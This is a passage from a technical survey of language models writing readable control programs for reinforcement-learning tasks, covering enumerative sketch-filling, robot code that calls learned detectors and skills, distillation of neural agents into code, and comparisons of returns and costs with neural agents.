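On HalfCheetah the return was 3,959, and the robot ran 213 metres in 1,000 steps. On nine of the ten tasks, the policies beat two systems that plan with a model-written simulation of the environment. On six tasks they also beat a planner that used MuJoCo itself, so inaccurate simulations cannot be planning's only weakness on those tasks.

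None of these comparisons shows whether the model's features help. That would take a test of the same random search on the raw observations, which Ahmed and colleagues did not run. Mania and colleagues had done so eight years earlier, without a language model:

| Task | Return with model-written features | Return with raw observations | Steps for raw observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 321 | 361 | 1 million |
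| HalfCheetah | 3,959 | 5,024 | 10 million |
| Hopper | 1,155 | 3,306 | 2 million |
| Walker2d | 1,389 | 4,205 | 5 million |
| Ant | 1,004 | 2,072 | 10 million |

The two columns of returns are not strictly comparable. Mania and colleagues used older versions of the tasks, and in training they removed the bonus that some tasks give for staying upright. Swimmer and HalfCheetah have no such bonus, and policies using raw observations scored higher on both. However, the raw-observation policy for HalfCheetah had reached a return of only 2,345 after 1 million steps. The model's features might reduce the number of training steps needed, but Ahmed and colleagues give no step count for MuJoCo.

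The model's features shrink the search only a little. HalfCheetah has 17 observations and six motors, so a policy needs 102 weights with raw observations and 84 with the model's 14 features. According to the prompt, a useless feature does no harm, but each one adds six weights to fit. After fitting, the larger weights were mostly on the robot's current state and the smaller ones on the clock features, which raw observations lack.

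Other kinds of program can also score much higher on HalfCheetah. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Codex scored 11,837 with a program that combined readable rules with planning during the run.

### A program with a hole in it

Numerical search cannot choose between "go to the ball" and "go to the goal". An enumerator, which tries every short expression that a grammar allows, can. Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, let a coding agent call one as a tool. They call the method agentic sketching. The agent writes a program with a gap, the sketch, and the enumerator fills the gap. This is one of their sketches:

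```
(if empty
    (if amAttacker (goto target) HOLE)
    use)
```

A character that is holding something uses it. If it is empty-handed and is the attacker, it goes to the target. The program leaves a hole for what an empty-handed character does when it is not the attacker. The hole could be filled with `(go (maxDirection (raydist #0)))`, which moves the character in the direction with the longest clear line ahead.

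The agent sets the maximum size of the missing expression. The enumerator inserts each candidate, runs the complete program in the game, and returns the best candidates of each size. The agent can then accept one, allow larger expressions or write a different sketch.

The number of expressions grows very quickly. In a toy language whose only expressions are x and f(E, E), the number with depth at most d is

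N(d) = 1 + N(d − 1)².

Starting from N(1) = 1, this gives 2, 5, 26, 677 and then 458,330 at depth six. If a rule forbids f as the second argument of another f, only six expressions remain at that depth.

Gumin and colleagues call such rules antipatterns. One excludes `(if (not B) X Y)`, because `(if B Y X)` does the same thing. Discarding an expression early also removes every larger program that would have contained it. The agent can add rules for a particular sketch, such as banning `empty` and `amAttacker` from the hole in the example above, since their values are already known there. These extra rules raised the score in eight of the 14 games and made no difference in the other six.

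Some antipatterns also exclude programs that behave differently from all the remaining ones, when the researchers judged the difference unlikely to matter. This speeds up the search but could rule out the best policy.

### Fourteen games in twenty minutes each

The 14 games involve movement in continuous space, including chasing, hiding, finding a way around walls, dodgeball and football. All the programs use the same DSL. Gumin and colleagues gave each method 20 minutes per game. The coding agent was Codex with GPT-5.5, and the enumerator ran on a laptop. They divided each score by the enumerator's score on the same game and averaged the results:

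| Method | Average normalized score | Average programs tested per game |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent alone | 0.76 | 539 |
| Enumeration alone | 1.00 | 1,990,000 |
| Both (agentic sketching) | 1.23 | 171,000 |

The combined method beat pure enumeration in 12 games, tied in one and lost in Dodgeball. It tested fewer programs because the language model took up 91% of the time.

In one game, a mouse presses a button to make cheese appear and then collects it. The enumerator found a policy that circles the button until the map is full of cheese and only then collects it, which saves many trips. The coding agent missed this policy. When the researchers showed it such winning policies and asked why it had missed them, it usually blamed a narrow view of the task and too little exploration. These explanations may not describe what happened, but the agent tested only 539 programs, so it had little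 chance of finding an unexpected policy.

Gumin and colleagues also trained PPO on each game for 100 million frames, which took 140 minutes on average. Its normalized scores average about 1.56, higher than any of the program searches. (This average and those in the table cover 13 games, because the enumerator's score in Football was negative.)

Two games account for PPO's lead. PPO scored 157 in ButtonCats and 35 in Chase, while agentic sketching scored 24 and 8. Without these two games, PPO averages about 0.63 and agentic sketching stays at 1.23. In ButtonCats, both methods learned to circle a button and press it, but PPO scored higher because the DSL does not let programs press it as often.

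A policy's score in a game is its worst result over 5 to 50 random seeds. This rule suits a designer who needs a character to work on every level. It also makes the search fast, because the enumerator can abandon a program after one bad seed. Testing a program took 1.07 rollouts on average.

But the searches selected programs by this rule, while PPO trains for the average return. In MouseCats, where a mouse has to avoid cats, PPO's worst score was 595 and its average was 3,031, while agentic sketching's worst was 1,572. Gumin and colleagues give no averages for the programs, so we can't tell which method does better on a typical level. The program scores also appear to come from the seeds used to select them, whereas PPO was tested on new seeds.

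### Dividing the work

A builder can give the language model the decisions that require understanding the task: which quantities matter, what stages the task has, and when to switch between them. Enumeration suits short expressions in a small vocabulary if the simulator is fast. The laptop in the 14-game study tested about 1,700 programs a second. Numerical search is better suited to setting thresholds, gains and weights.

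Enumeration and numerical search can also be combined. The DSL of Gumin and colleagues contains only one numerical constant, 2.5, so their programs cannot tune a distance or a delay. They tried to add numerical optimization but found no efficient way to do it. *Scheduling That Speaks* combined a search over structure with fitted constants, though for a narrower task.

Some numbers in a program should stay fixed. To test how much tuning alone could achieve, Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model choose at most eight constants per program to tune, such as step sizes and thresholds. It had to leave out array sizes, numbers that define the problem, and mathematical constants like π.

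Bosio and colleagues let numerical search adjust every number, and in some of their finished programs it chose values that make a condition always true. The ball-in-cup policy moves the cup sideways only if the distance to the ball is greater than −12.071, which it always is. The quadruped policy first checks whether a measure of uprightness is below 1.131. That measure cannot exceed 1, so two later branches, each with 12 motor commands, never run. These conditions, which the model wrote, no longer have any effect, and the builder should delete them from the code.

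A constant that has no effect on the return is a sign of a fault in the program's structure. In the Flappy Bird controller, three tests of the bird's speed lead to "do nothing" whether they are true or false, so tuning their thresholds changes nothing. If refitting all the constants barely helps, as with reversed gravity, the model needs to write a new structure. A numerical search can replace the model when its revisions keep changing only numbers.

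Tuning can also fit a constant too closely to one version of an environment. In *A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization*, tuning raised the score of a policy for a game with apples from 1.131 to 1.328, but the optimizer set one threshold to 0.299, and the apples die at 0.30. A slight change in the game could put the policy on the wrong side of that limit, so fitting constants under several versions of the physics is safer.

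The main risk with enumeration is that the sketch excludes the right answer, because filling the hole cannot fix the code around it. In the 14-game study, the agent wrote about 11 different sketches per game. Instead of committing to a sketch, *Narcissus* (2026) collects complete programs from a language model once and uses them to decide which expressions the enumerator should try first, while keeping every rule of the grammar available. However, it learns from examples of correct outputs, while a policy search usually has only the return.

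## Programs that call learned perception and learned skills

In most of the programs described so far, a simulator, or software such as OCAtari, supplies the values of expressions like `ball.y` or `target`. A robot with a camera has only an image, and nobody knows how to write a few lines of code that find a mug in any kitchen. Builders therefore let the program call neural networks for the parts that are hard to write as code. One network may find objects in the image and another may carry out a movement, while ordinary code decides what to do with the results.

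### A program that tidies a table

Suppose a robot has to move mugs from a table to a shelf, and its camera shows only the table. In this invented program, `detect` and `grasp` are neural networks that someone has already trained:

```python
def tidy():
    for attempt in range(20):
        found = detect(camera.image(), "mug")
        mugs = [m for m in found if m.score > 0.6]
        if not mugs:
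            return "table is clear"
        best = max(mugs, key=lambda m: m.score)
        if grasp(best):
            place(shelf_position)
    return "gave up"
```

`detect` returns regions of the image, each with a score from 0 to 1 for how well it matches the word "mug". The program drops every region that scores 0.6 or less and tries to pick up the object in the highest-scoring region that remains. `grasp` returns whether it succeeded, and the loop starts again with a new image.

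Reading the program shows several faults. It puts every mug in the same place, so the second lands on the first. It reports a clear table whenever it detects no mugs, even if the lights are off. If `grasp` fails on the highest-scoring mug, the program will probably choose the same mug again, up to 20 times, and ignore the others. A reader can also notice what is missing, such as a check that the mug is empty.

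A reader can't tell from the code whether `detect` will score a white mug on a white tablecloth at 0.3 or a candle holder at 0.9, or whether `grasp` will tip over tall mugs. Those behaviors depend on the learned weights.

The threshold of 0.6 is a borderline case. Anyone can see it, change it, and predict that a higher value will make the robot miss more mugs and pick up fewer candle holders, but choosing a good value requires measuring the scores this detector gives to real mugs.

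Both kinds of fault appear in *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language models that write robot programs. One generated program checks whether the robot has lifted a red cube by looking for the cube in a new image. If it finds no cube, it treats the grasp as failed, opens the gripper and tries again. A careful reader can see in advance that the program would drop a cube it was holding if the gripper hid the cube from view.

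The other kind of fault affected a task in which the robot had to put a can of alphabet soup in a basket. SAM 3, a neural network that marks the region of an image matching a description, often marked a can of tomato sauce instead. After the researchers swapped the objects' starting positions, the robot succeeded in 1 of 50 trials. Poor grasps and collisions also contributed to failures in this group of tasks. No reader could have predicted from the program that SAM 3 would confuse the cans.

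### From spoken commands to a library of skills

Liang and colleagues at Google were the first to describe this design clearly, in *Code as Policies* (2022). They showed a language model several commands, written as comments, each followed by matching code. Given a new command, the model wrote a program that processed the output of object detectors and passed numbers to ready-made movement functions.

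The model could also call functions that did not exist yet, and the system then had it write them. In the table example, the model might call `free_spot(shelf)` and define that function afterwards, which would keep the robot from stacking the mugs.

*Voyager* (2023) added a growing library of working code. Its agent plays Minecraft, an open-ended game of exploring and building. A language model proposes the next task, writes code for it, and checks whether the code succeeded. The model revises failed code using the error messages, and successful code goes into the library, where later programs can call it. The agent could reuse this library in a new Minecraft world.

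*VoyagerVision* (2025) explains that the skills are JavaScript programs that control the character through Mineflayer, a software interface to the game. They contain no neural networks and can be read down to the Mineflayer calls, but the approach needs a similar interface to work elsewhere. If the language model accepts a faulty skill into the shared library, every later skill that calls it will have the same fault, although repairing that one skill fixes them all.

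### Learned skills in NetHack

When no such interface exists, a builder can train the skills. Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024) did this in *MaestroMotif* for NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game with randomly generated levels. They described five skills in words. The Discoverer explores, collects items and fights. The Descender and Ascender find stairs, the Merchant trades with shopkeepers, and the Worshipper uses altars to check whether items are cursed.

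The system turns these descriptions into skills as follows:

1. A language model looks at pairs of moments from recorded games and picks the one that better fits a skill's description. A neural network learns a reward function from these choices.
2. A larger language model writes Python functions that determine when each skill may start and when it must stop.
3. The larger model also writes a program that switches between the skills during training.
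4. PPO trains one network to perform all five skills, with an extra input that indicates which skill is active.

For a new task, the larger model writes only a new program for choosing among the skills, and the network needs no further training. One task is to stay on the first level until reaching experience level 4, then find a shopkeeper and sell an item, and then survive for another 300 steps. The core of such a program could be as short as this sketch:

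```python
if experience < 4:
    return DISCOVERER
if not sold_item:
    return MERCHANT if shopkeeper_visible else DESCENDER
return DISCOVERER
```

The table shows success rates on six tasks. The last column gives the results for a network that learned each task separately, using a reward derived from a language model's preferences.

| Task | Code choosing among skills | Language model choosing every action | Network trained for the task |
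|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the Gnomish Mines | 46% | 0.1% | 9% |
| Reach Delphi | 29% | 0% | 2% |
| Reach Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Collect gold, defeat 25 monsters, then quit | 24.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gain experience, sell an item, then survive | 7.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Find the Mines, eat there, then reach Delphi | 7.9% | 0% | 0% |

The last three tasks require remembering which stages are complete. A program can do this with a few variables, while a network trained on a single reward has to discover the whole sequence. But some of the advantage probably comes from the researchers, who chose five useful skills and described when to use them. The programs can also only produce behaviour that these skills allow.

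The sketch above is easy to follow, yet programs for its task succeeded only 7% of the time. A reader can check from the code that the stages are in the right order, but not how often the Discoverer survives to experience level 4. A builder can't tell from the success rate alone whether the program chose the wrong skill or the skill itself failed, so they should record which skill was active whenever the character died.

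### When the ready-made functions disappear

Programs like these depend heavily on the functions that people give them. Early robot systems included functions as specific as `stack_objs_in_order()`, which left little for the language model to work out. To measure this dependence, Fu and colleagues tested 12 language models on seven simulated robot-arm tasks under four conditions, with 100 trials per task in each:

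| Condition | Source of object positions | Functions available |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | The simulator, without errors | High-level |
| S2 | Neural networks reading the camera | High-level |
| S3 | Neural networks reading the camera | Low-level, with examples of their use |
| S4 | Neural networks reading the camera | Low-level, without examples |

A program can get the red cube's position and move the gripper there in two lines if it has high-level functions. With low-level functions, it has to mark the cube in the image, convert the pixels to 3D points, get possible grasps, convert those from the camera's coordinates to the robot's, and calculate the joint angles.

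The average success rate fell at every step from S1 to S4. More programs crashed at the lower levels, but that explains only part of the drop. Seven of the researchers, all with at least two years of robotics programming experience, wrote and debugged programs that succeeded 88.5% of the time on average. No model matched them in a single attempt under S4. The models were released in 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

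Feedback during the task recovered much of the loss. In CaP-Agent0, a language model writes a program, receives the program's printed output and any errors, and then writes another program that continues from the robot's current position. A separate vision model describes in words what has changed in the scene. Results were worse when the programming model received the camera images directly than when it received only the printed output. CaP-Agent0 also merges nine candidate programs into one and has a library of nine helper functions, which the researchers used a model to extract from successful programs.

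With low-level functions and candidates from three language models, CaP-Agent0 had these success rates:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Wipe up a spill | 100% |
| Stack two cubes | 98% |
| Lift a cube | 97% |
| Reverse a stack of cubes | 89% |
| Lift an object with two arms | 74% |
| Hand an object from one arm to the other | 20% |
| Insert a peg | 0% |

On four of the seven tasks, this does about as well as the human-written programs or better. But the language model has to run throughout the task, so the result is no longer a standalone policy.

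The failure on peg insertion fits the view in the survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) that the main difficulty for robot code is the gap between discrete symbols and continuous, unpredictable physical contact. Fu and colleagues propose leaving movements that involve such contact to a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands. Code would still handle planning and recovery from failures, much as it does in MaestroMotif.

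They also compared CaP-Agent0 with VLA models on 30 household tasks, and neither kind of system was reliable enough to use. When objects had swapped places, the best VLA model succeeded in 25% of trials and CaP-Agent0 in 20%. When the instruction named a different object from the one in the VLA model's training, the VLA model succeeded in 1% and CaP-Agent0 in 16%. The program can search for the new name, whereas the VLA model had learned to associate the scene with its usual task.

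Some failures were plain programming mistakes. When asked to stack a red cube on a green one, a small language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote a program that opened the gripper above the green cube without first picking up the red one. Fu and colleagues then trained the language model itself with reinforcement learning, which raised its success rate at stacking from 4% to 44% in simulation, and from 12% to 76% on a physical arm (25 trials).

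### Perception written as code

A builder can also keep neural networks out of the policy altogether. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite*, Kumar (2026) had the coding agent Claude Code write both the vision code and the low-level controller for a simulated robot arm. After each failed trial, the agent received images, a log of the stages the robot had reached, and the current code, and rewrote the program.

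One task was to put a cola can in a bin. The first program searched for a silver object, but the can appeared red in the camera image, so the arm never started to descend. The second averaged the positions of all red pixels, including those of a red marker on the bin, so the arm moved towards the bin. The third used only the largest connected red region and succeeded, as it did in 20 further trials.

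Stacking two cubes took much longer because the placement had to be accurate to about 2 cm. For the first six revisions, the agent adjusted the controller and the success rate stayed at 0%. It then noticed that the position errors were too large for the controller to explain, and found a wrong sign in the formula that converts a pixel's row to a position in space:

y = (v − c) d / f

v is the pixel's row, c is the middle row of the image, d is the distance from the camera, and f is the focal length measured in pixels. Suppose that a cube is 0.9 metres away and 10 rows from the middle, and that f is 300. The correct result is 3 cm, and the wrong sign gives −3 cm, an error of 6 cm. Correcting this and a second camera error reduced the position errors from between 5 and 8 cm to less than 2 cm. The success rate reached 70%, and eventually 91% with the twentieth version.

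If a neural detector had been 6 cm off, there would have been no faulty line to find, though a builder could have measured the error and subtracted it, or retrained the network. Readable code did not guarantee a solution. In the remaining failures, the gripper's fingers knocked the lower cube. The agent recognised this from the images but never found a way to avoid it.

The results also depend on the agent. Codex, running GPT-5.3, failed to solve any of Kumar's three tasks with the same number of attempts.

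Weng's first-person shooter controller in *Learning Beyond Gradients* handles a more varied scene, the D3 Battle level of VizDoom, a research version of the game Doom. The program shoots monsters when it detects them, searches for supplies when health or ammunition is low, and explores otherwise. To find monsters and supplies, it marks every pixel within a certain colour range and groups neighbouring marked pixels into connected components, each of which may be an object. The program gets the player's health, ammunition and number of kills directly from the game.

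The controller averaged 557 points over ten random seeds, with scores from 440 to 715. Weng gives no neural score. Codex developed the controller by watching ten-seed runs, so the average may be too high if the final test used the same seeds.

A simpler VizDoom level, in which the player has to collect a medical kit at the right moment, suggests roughly how much hand-written perception lowers the score. A program with access to object information scored about 1.01, and one that found the kit by its brightness on the screen averaged 0.94. Its worst seed scored only 0.29, so its perception or timing can still fail badly.

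Colour rules are tied to the appearance of one game. A monster with a new texture, a darker corridor or a wall the same colour as a monster could each require another rule. A neural detector trained on varied images can handle many such changes without anyone editing it. Weng cannot imagine pure Python code solving ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, and suggests using small neural networks for perception and code for rules, safety limits and recovery. The advantage of colour rules is that anyone can trace a false detection to particular pixels and a particular threshold.

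### Testing and logging the learned parts

When a program calls a learned detector, a reader can see that the robot reached for a can because the detector's score was above 0.6, but not why the score was so high. Builders therefore have to test the detector rather than read it.

Replacing the network's output with exact information shows which part caused a failure. In Fu and colleagues' benchmark, the difference between S1 and S2 measures how much perception contributes to failures. Suppose the tidying program succeeds in 95% of simulated trials when it receives the mugs' true positions, but in only 60% when it uses the camera. Most of the failures with the camera then come from perception, so rewriting the plan would help little. Fu and colleagues trained their language model under S1 because, under S2, a bad detection can make a correct program fail, and training would then penalise the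 model for writing it.

The detector also needs its own test, with images from the place where the robot will work. Average accuracy can hide a pair of objects that the network regularly confuses, like the soup and the sauce, so the results should list mistakes by object. Testers can use the same images to set the score threshold.

It also matters whether failures repeat. If `grasp` succeeds 80% of the time and its failures are independent, at least one of three attempts will succeed 99.2% of the time. But a detector that mistakes one can for another will probably do so in the next image too, and retrying won't help.

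Code that calls a network can catch some of its errors. In one of Fu and colleagues' trials, the grasp planner proposed a grasp about 65 cm from the cube. The language model detected this from the printed output and added a check that rejects any grasp within 20 cm of the robot's base, where this one was. Comparing the grasp's position with the cube's would also catch bad grasps elsewhere.

Such checks are ordinary code, so people can review them. Another generated program accepts only grasps that point downwards. According to a comment, the tilt must be at least 60 degrees, but the condition accepts any grasp steeper than 30 degrees below the horizontal.

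For each decision, the program should log enough for someone to reconstruct it later:

- the image, the object name it searched for, and the version of the network
- every candidate and its score, including the rejected ones
- the branch the program took and the values that led to it
- when each learned skill started and stopped, and which condition stopped it
- whether the skill reported success, and what a separate sensor measured

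Logging the rejected candidates lets a builder test a new threshold on old recordings without running the robot. The log should also distinguish "no mug detected" from "no mug on the table", which the tidying program treats as the same.

The separate sensor matters because a program often checks its work with the same network that made the mistake. If SAM 3 marks the sauce as soup before the grasp, it may well do so again afterwards, and the program will record a success. Fu and colleagues tried a prompt that told the language model to distrust its logs and demand evidence that each step had worked, but the average success rate fell from 68.3% to 65.4%. A scale under the basket would be a better check if the two cans differ in weight.

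## Turning a trained neural agent into code

Sometimes a good neural agent already exists, and the builder wants a program that behaves like it. Producing such a program is called distillation, and the neural agent is called the teacher. The distilled program replaces the whole network, whereas the robot programs above call networks for single jobs such as finding a mug.

Someone may turn a trained neural agent into code to get a replacement that runs faster or is easier to change, or to explain what the agent does. Code that replaces the agent has to achieve a similar return but can take different actions, while code that explains it has to choose the same actions, including the bad ones.

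### Learning from disagreements

The simplest method is to record the teacher's play and ask a language model for a program that chooses the same actions. As with the racing programs of NDPS, though, the program soon gets into situations that the recordings don't cover, so the loop also collects the teacher's choices there:

```
record = states and actions from the teacher's episodes
program = model(description, sample of record)
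repeat until the budget runs out:
    run the program and save the states it reaches
    get the teacher's action in each of those states
    errors = states where the two actions differ
    program = model(description, program, sample of errors)
    measure agreement and return on new episodes
keep the best version
```

The builder needs the teacher itself for this, since a log of its past games doesn't include the actions it would take in new states. If the teacher samples its actions from a probability distribution, it is better to compare the program with the teacher's most probable action, because otherwise some of the errors will be due to chance.

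*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) tested whether this step helps, without using a language model, by training small policies, such as decision trees, to copy reinforcement-learning agents. Policies that learned the agent's actions in states they had reached themselves, a method called DAgger, did better than policies that learned only from states the agent had reached.

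### How 95% agreement can earn nothing

In a small puzzle like Karel's DoorKey, the teacher might take 20 steps (the numbers here are invented). It makes seven moves to reach the key, picks it up on step 8, makes 11 moves to the goal and puts down a marker. It earns 0.5 for picking up the key, which opens the wall, and 0.5 for putting down the marker.

Program A makes the same moves as the teacher but walks over the key without picking it up. It agrees with the teacher on 19 of the teacher's 20 recorded states, or 95%. When it runs, however, the wall stays closed, and the program spends the last 12 steps walking into the wall. Its return is 0 instead of 1.

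On step 8, the teacher would have picked up the key, but program A does not. In each of the 12 states program A reaches after that, the teacher would have gone back for it. Program A agrees with the teacher in only 7 of the 20 states it reaches, or 35%. Twelve of the 13 disagreements follow from the first, so the most useful thing to send the language model is the first disagreement in each episode.

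Program B takes a different route of the same length. It disagrees with the teacher on 6 of the 20 recorded states, an agreement of 70%, but its return is 1. Program B is the better replacement for the teacher, though neither program is a good explanation of it. A single agreement score would have favoured program A. Listing agreement separately for each action would have shown that program A matches the teacher on every move but on no pickups.

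### What researchers have tried

Published studies in which a language model writes code to match an agent trained by reinforcement learning are hard to find. The closest studies either copy a neural agent without a language model or use a language model to copy something else.

*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) belongs to the first group. It rewrites a trained neural policy as a short program in Prolog, a language based on logical rules. The task is small enough for the return to be calculated exactly. The program plays at least as well as the network. A further stage expands it to raise the return, after which it plays better than the network. This makes it a better replacement for the network but can make it a worse explanation of it, because the two no longer have to match. As future work, the paper suggests letting a language model draft the rules.

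In *Program Distillation* (Zheng, Ren and He, 2026), "distillation" means having language models write control programs from their own knowledge of the task, rather than by copying an agent.

The closest work that does use a language model infers programs from observed behaviour. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, recorded agents moving around a grid and carrying coloured blocks. Their method, ROTE, has a language model write many Python programs that might explain an agent's actions, and then weights each program λ by how well it fits:

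p(λ | history) ∝ p(λ) Πᵢ p(aᵢ | oᵢ, λ)

Here p(λ) is the program's weight before any observation, and aᵢ is the action the agent took after observing oᵢ. ROTE assigns a probability of 1 − ε to the action a program predicts and divides ε equally among the other actions. With six possible actions and ε = 0.1 (an invented value), a correct prediction multiplies the program's weight by 0.9 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.02, so each extra mistake makes a program 45 times less likely. To predict the next action, ROTE takes a weighted vote of the best programs.

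Ten of the agents followed scripts that the researchers had written, such as patrolling the border or collecting blue blocks. Ten people acted out the same behaviours. The best version of ROTE predicted several actions ahead with 52% accuracy for the scripted agents and 33% for the people. A language model that predicted the actions directly, without writing a program, scored 34% and 18%. Random guessing among six actions would be right 17% of the time.

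Human observers did not do significantly better than ROTE overall. They were better at predicting goal-directed behaviour, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, while ROTE did better on some repetitive patterns. Agents trained by reinforcement learning usually pursue goals, so they may be among the harder agents for ROTE to predict.

These figures probably understate what a builder could achieve today. The language models had at most 16 billion parameters, and ROTE was given only a short stretch of behaviour. Someone who owns a neural agent can query it in as many states as the budget allows.

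More data and a larger search can produce much closer matches, but the programs are harder to read. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) adapted FunSearch to write programs that predict the choices of three species. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) then used AlphaEvolve on data from people, rats, flies and monkeys choosing repeatedly between options with changing rewards.

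Their best-fitting programs predicted the choices about as well as neural networks trained on the same data. But these programs were long and repetitive, and they scored about 13 times as high as scientists' handwritten models on a standard estimate of the effort needed to understand code.

A second search simplified the programs while keeping their accuracy above a set minimum. With the lowest minimum, the effort fell to about a tenth of its original value, and the researchers found the programs easy to understand, though they predicted less well. With the highest, it fell only to 30%, and the researchers often could not fully understand the programs. With a complicated neural agent, researchers may similarly have to choose between a close copy and a readable one.

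A language model can also describe an agent's policy in prose, as *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) does for reinforcement-learning agents. In a user study, people preferred these summaries to recorded demonstrations and identified agents at least as well from the summaries. However, a summary cannot play the game, so a builder cannot measure its return or compare its actions with the agent's.

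### What a match proves

In *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*, Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026) successfully turned small neural agents into formulas. They evolved the agents on a grid, where the agents eat grass and die when they run out of energy. To write the formulas, they trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) on 450,100 random formulas instead of human text. It reads 64 examples of an agent's choices and writes a formula in under a second. On 243 agents, its formulas were more accurate on average than those that a genetic algorithm found in 45 minutes per agent.

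For one agent, the result was:

argmax(grass to the left, grass above, grass to the right, age)

The agent's age and the three grass values all lie between 0 and 1. The agent moves down if its age is larger than all three grass values. Otherwise, it moves left, up or right, towards the most grass. The formula gave the wrong action for 3 of 512 inputs.

Wang and colleagues generated these inputs at random, so a newborn agent surrounded by grass was as likely as an old one in a desert. A living agent meets some combinations far more often than others, and the formula's accuracy on those common combinations could be higher or lower than 99%.

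If a program matches its teacher in all of n randomly chosen states, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. For 1,000 states that is 0.3%, or about three decisions in an episode of 1,000 steps. The DoorKey example shows how much a single differing decision can matter.

A program can also match the agent's actions without computing them the way the network does. Suppose an agent learned to reach a goal that was always in the bottom right corner. A program that walks to the goal and one that walks to the bottom right corner would both match the agent in every training level. Finding out which one describes the agent requires a level with the goal somewhere else, and the network may compute its moves in a way that resembles neither. The program is therefore evidence of how the agent behaves in the kinds of states that the builder tested,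 but studying the network's computation requires other methods.

### When the model writes the strategy it expects

A language model's knowledge of sensible strategies helps it write a good policy, but can mislead it when it has to describe an existing one. Given recordings of the agent above, a model might write the obvious rule for a grass-eater, which is to move to the neighbouring cell with the most grass, or stay put if the current cell has more. This rule would match the formula on about 58% of random inputs, so a test would reveal the mistake. A behaviour that appears in only 2% of states would be much easier to miss.

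Common instructions can make the problem worse. Jha and colleagues, for example, ask for concise programs, and leaving out a rare habit makes a program shorter. ROTE's weights would penalise the omission only if at least one other program includes the habit; otherwise, the habit looks like noise.

The expected strategy can also mislead the reader. In one of the datasets of Kasenberg and colleagues, people chose between four options for points. The evolved programs appeared to use the textbook learning rule

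V ← V + α(r − V),

which moves the estimated value V of an option part of the way towards the latest reward r. With V = 40, r = 80 and α = 0.25 (invented numbers), the new value is 50. When the researchers automatically removed parts of the programs, they found that they could replace this rule with one that simply overwrites the old value, giving 80. They had read the code and seen the familiar rule. The simpler version predicted an unusual pattern in how earlier rewards affect later choices, and they found that pattern in the data.

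A builder can test for this problem by planting an odd habit in the teacher:

1. Choose a habit that has little effect on the return and that nobody would recommend. In Pong, for example, the paddle could go to the top of the screen whenever the ball is moving away and the agent has exactly 7 points.
2. Add the habit with a few lines of code around the neural agent. Retraining is unnecessary, because the language model sees only states and actions.
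3. Distil the original agent and the altered one with the same prompt, and check that the recordings of the altered agent include the habit and the score that triggers it.
4. Measure agreement separately in the states where the habit applies.

Suppose the habit changes the action in 25 of 1,000 test states. A program that copies the altered agent perfectly except for the habit would agree with it in 97.5% of the states, but in none of those 25. The copy of the original agent should not have the habit.

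If the habit is missing from the program, the builder can repeat the test with meaningless variable names and without telling the model which game it is. Sadmine and colleagues found that much of a model's useful knowledge in MicroRTS came from the names of functions, so removing names should weaken the model's expectations. If the habit then appears, those expectations probably caused the earlier omission.

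One of Jha and colleagues' scripted agents has a habit of this kind. It patrols the corners of the grid but detours around coloured blocks, as if touching them carried a penalty. Another agent patrols the border without avoiding the blocks, so a program for an ordinary patrol would fit much of the first agent's path. The researchers included the first agent to add complexity, though, and did not separately measure how often ROTE's programs predicted the detours.

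## Comparing returns and costs with neural agents

Someone who has no neural agent to distil can either train one or have a language model write a program. Three studies compare these options across many tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill used 19 environments of several kinds, Weng used 57 Atari games in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, and *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* covers 13 problems in fluid flow. On most of these tasks, the programs did about as well as neural agents or better. But the studies count costs differently, and some of the programs had help that the neural agents did not.

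### Nineteen environments

In PromptPO, the method of Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill, Gemini 3 Pro writes ten policies per round, and each one runs in the environment. The model then receives the best policy, its returns and some summary statistics computed by a function that the model also wrote. It writes a brief comparison of this policy with earlier ones, then writes the next ten.

For each environment, the researchers trained neural agents with one or more standard algorithms and kept the best. On the random grid worlds, they also tried 81 PPO settings per board. The step counts appear to cover only the winning setting, so finding the neural policy took more steps than the comparison shows.

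| Environments | Program's final return | Program's use of environment steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 random grid worlds | Equal | Far fewer |
| 1 maze | Equal | Far fewer |
| 4 robot-arm tasks (Meta-World) | Higher on one, equal on three | Fewer on all four |
| 6 tasks with joint torques (MuJoCo) | Lower on four | Fewer on Reacher, many more on Swimmer |
| Insulin, pandemic and traffic control | Higher on insulin and traffic, equal on the pandemic | Fewer on all three |

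PromptPO matched or beat the best neural agent in 15 of 19 environments. Those 15 include two grid worlds that neither solved, so only 13 count as successes. In 11 of the 19, PromptPO used less than a tenth as many interactions as the neural agent. Each result is an average over three seeds.

The grid worlds limit how much the model can rely on memory. Each is a 10-by-10 board with the start and the goal in opposite corners. The agent loses 1 point per step and earns 1,000 for reaching the goal, so the best possible return is about 982. Some cells hold the agent in place at random, some send it back to the start, and some end the episode with a penalty of 1,000. The model receives a number for each type of cell but not the number's meaning.

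On these boards, the best policy was among the first ten, which the model wrote before receiving any feedback. On the two unsolved boards, the agent must visit two special cells in the right order before reaching the goal earns a reward. Once the researchers described this requirement in the prompt, the model wrote a nearly optimal policy. Such a hint is much easier to give to a language model than to a neural agent, but researchers who compare the two should report when only one received it.

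The search reached lower final returns with five candidate policies per round than with ten, and it used more environment steps with 20.

### Fifty-seven Atari games

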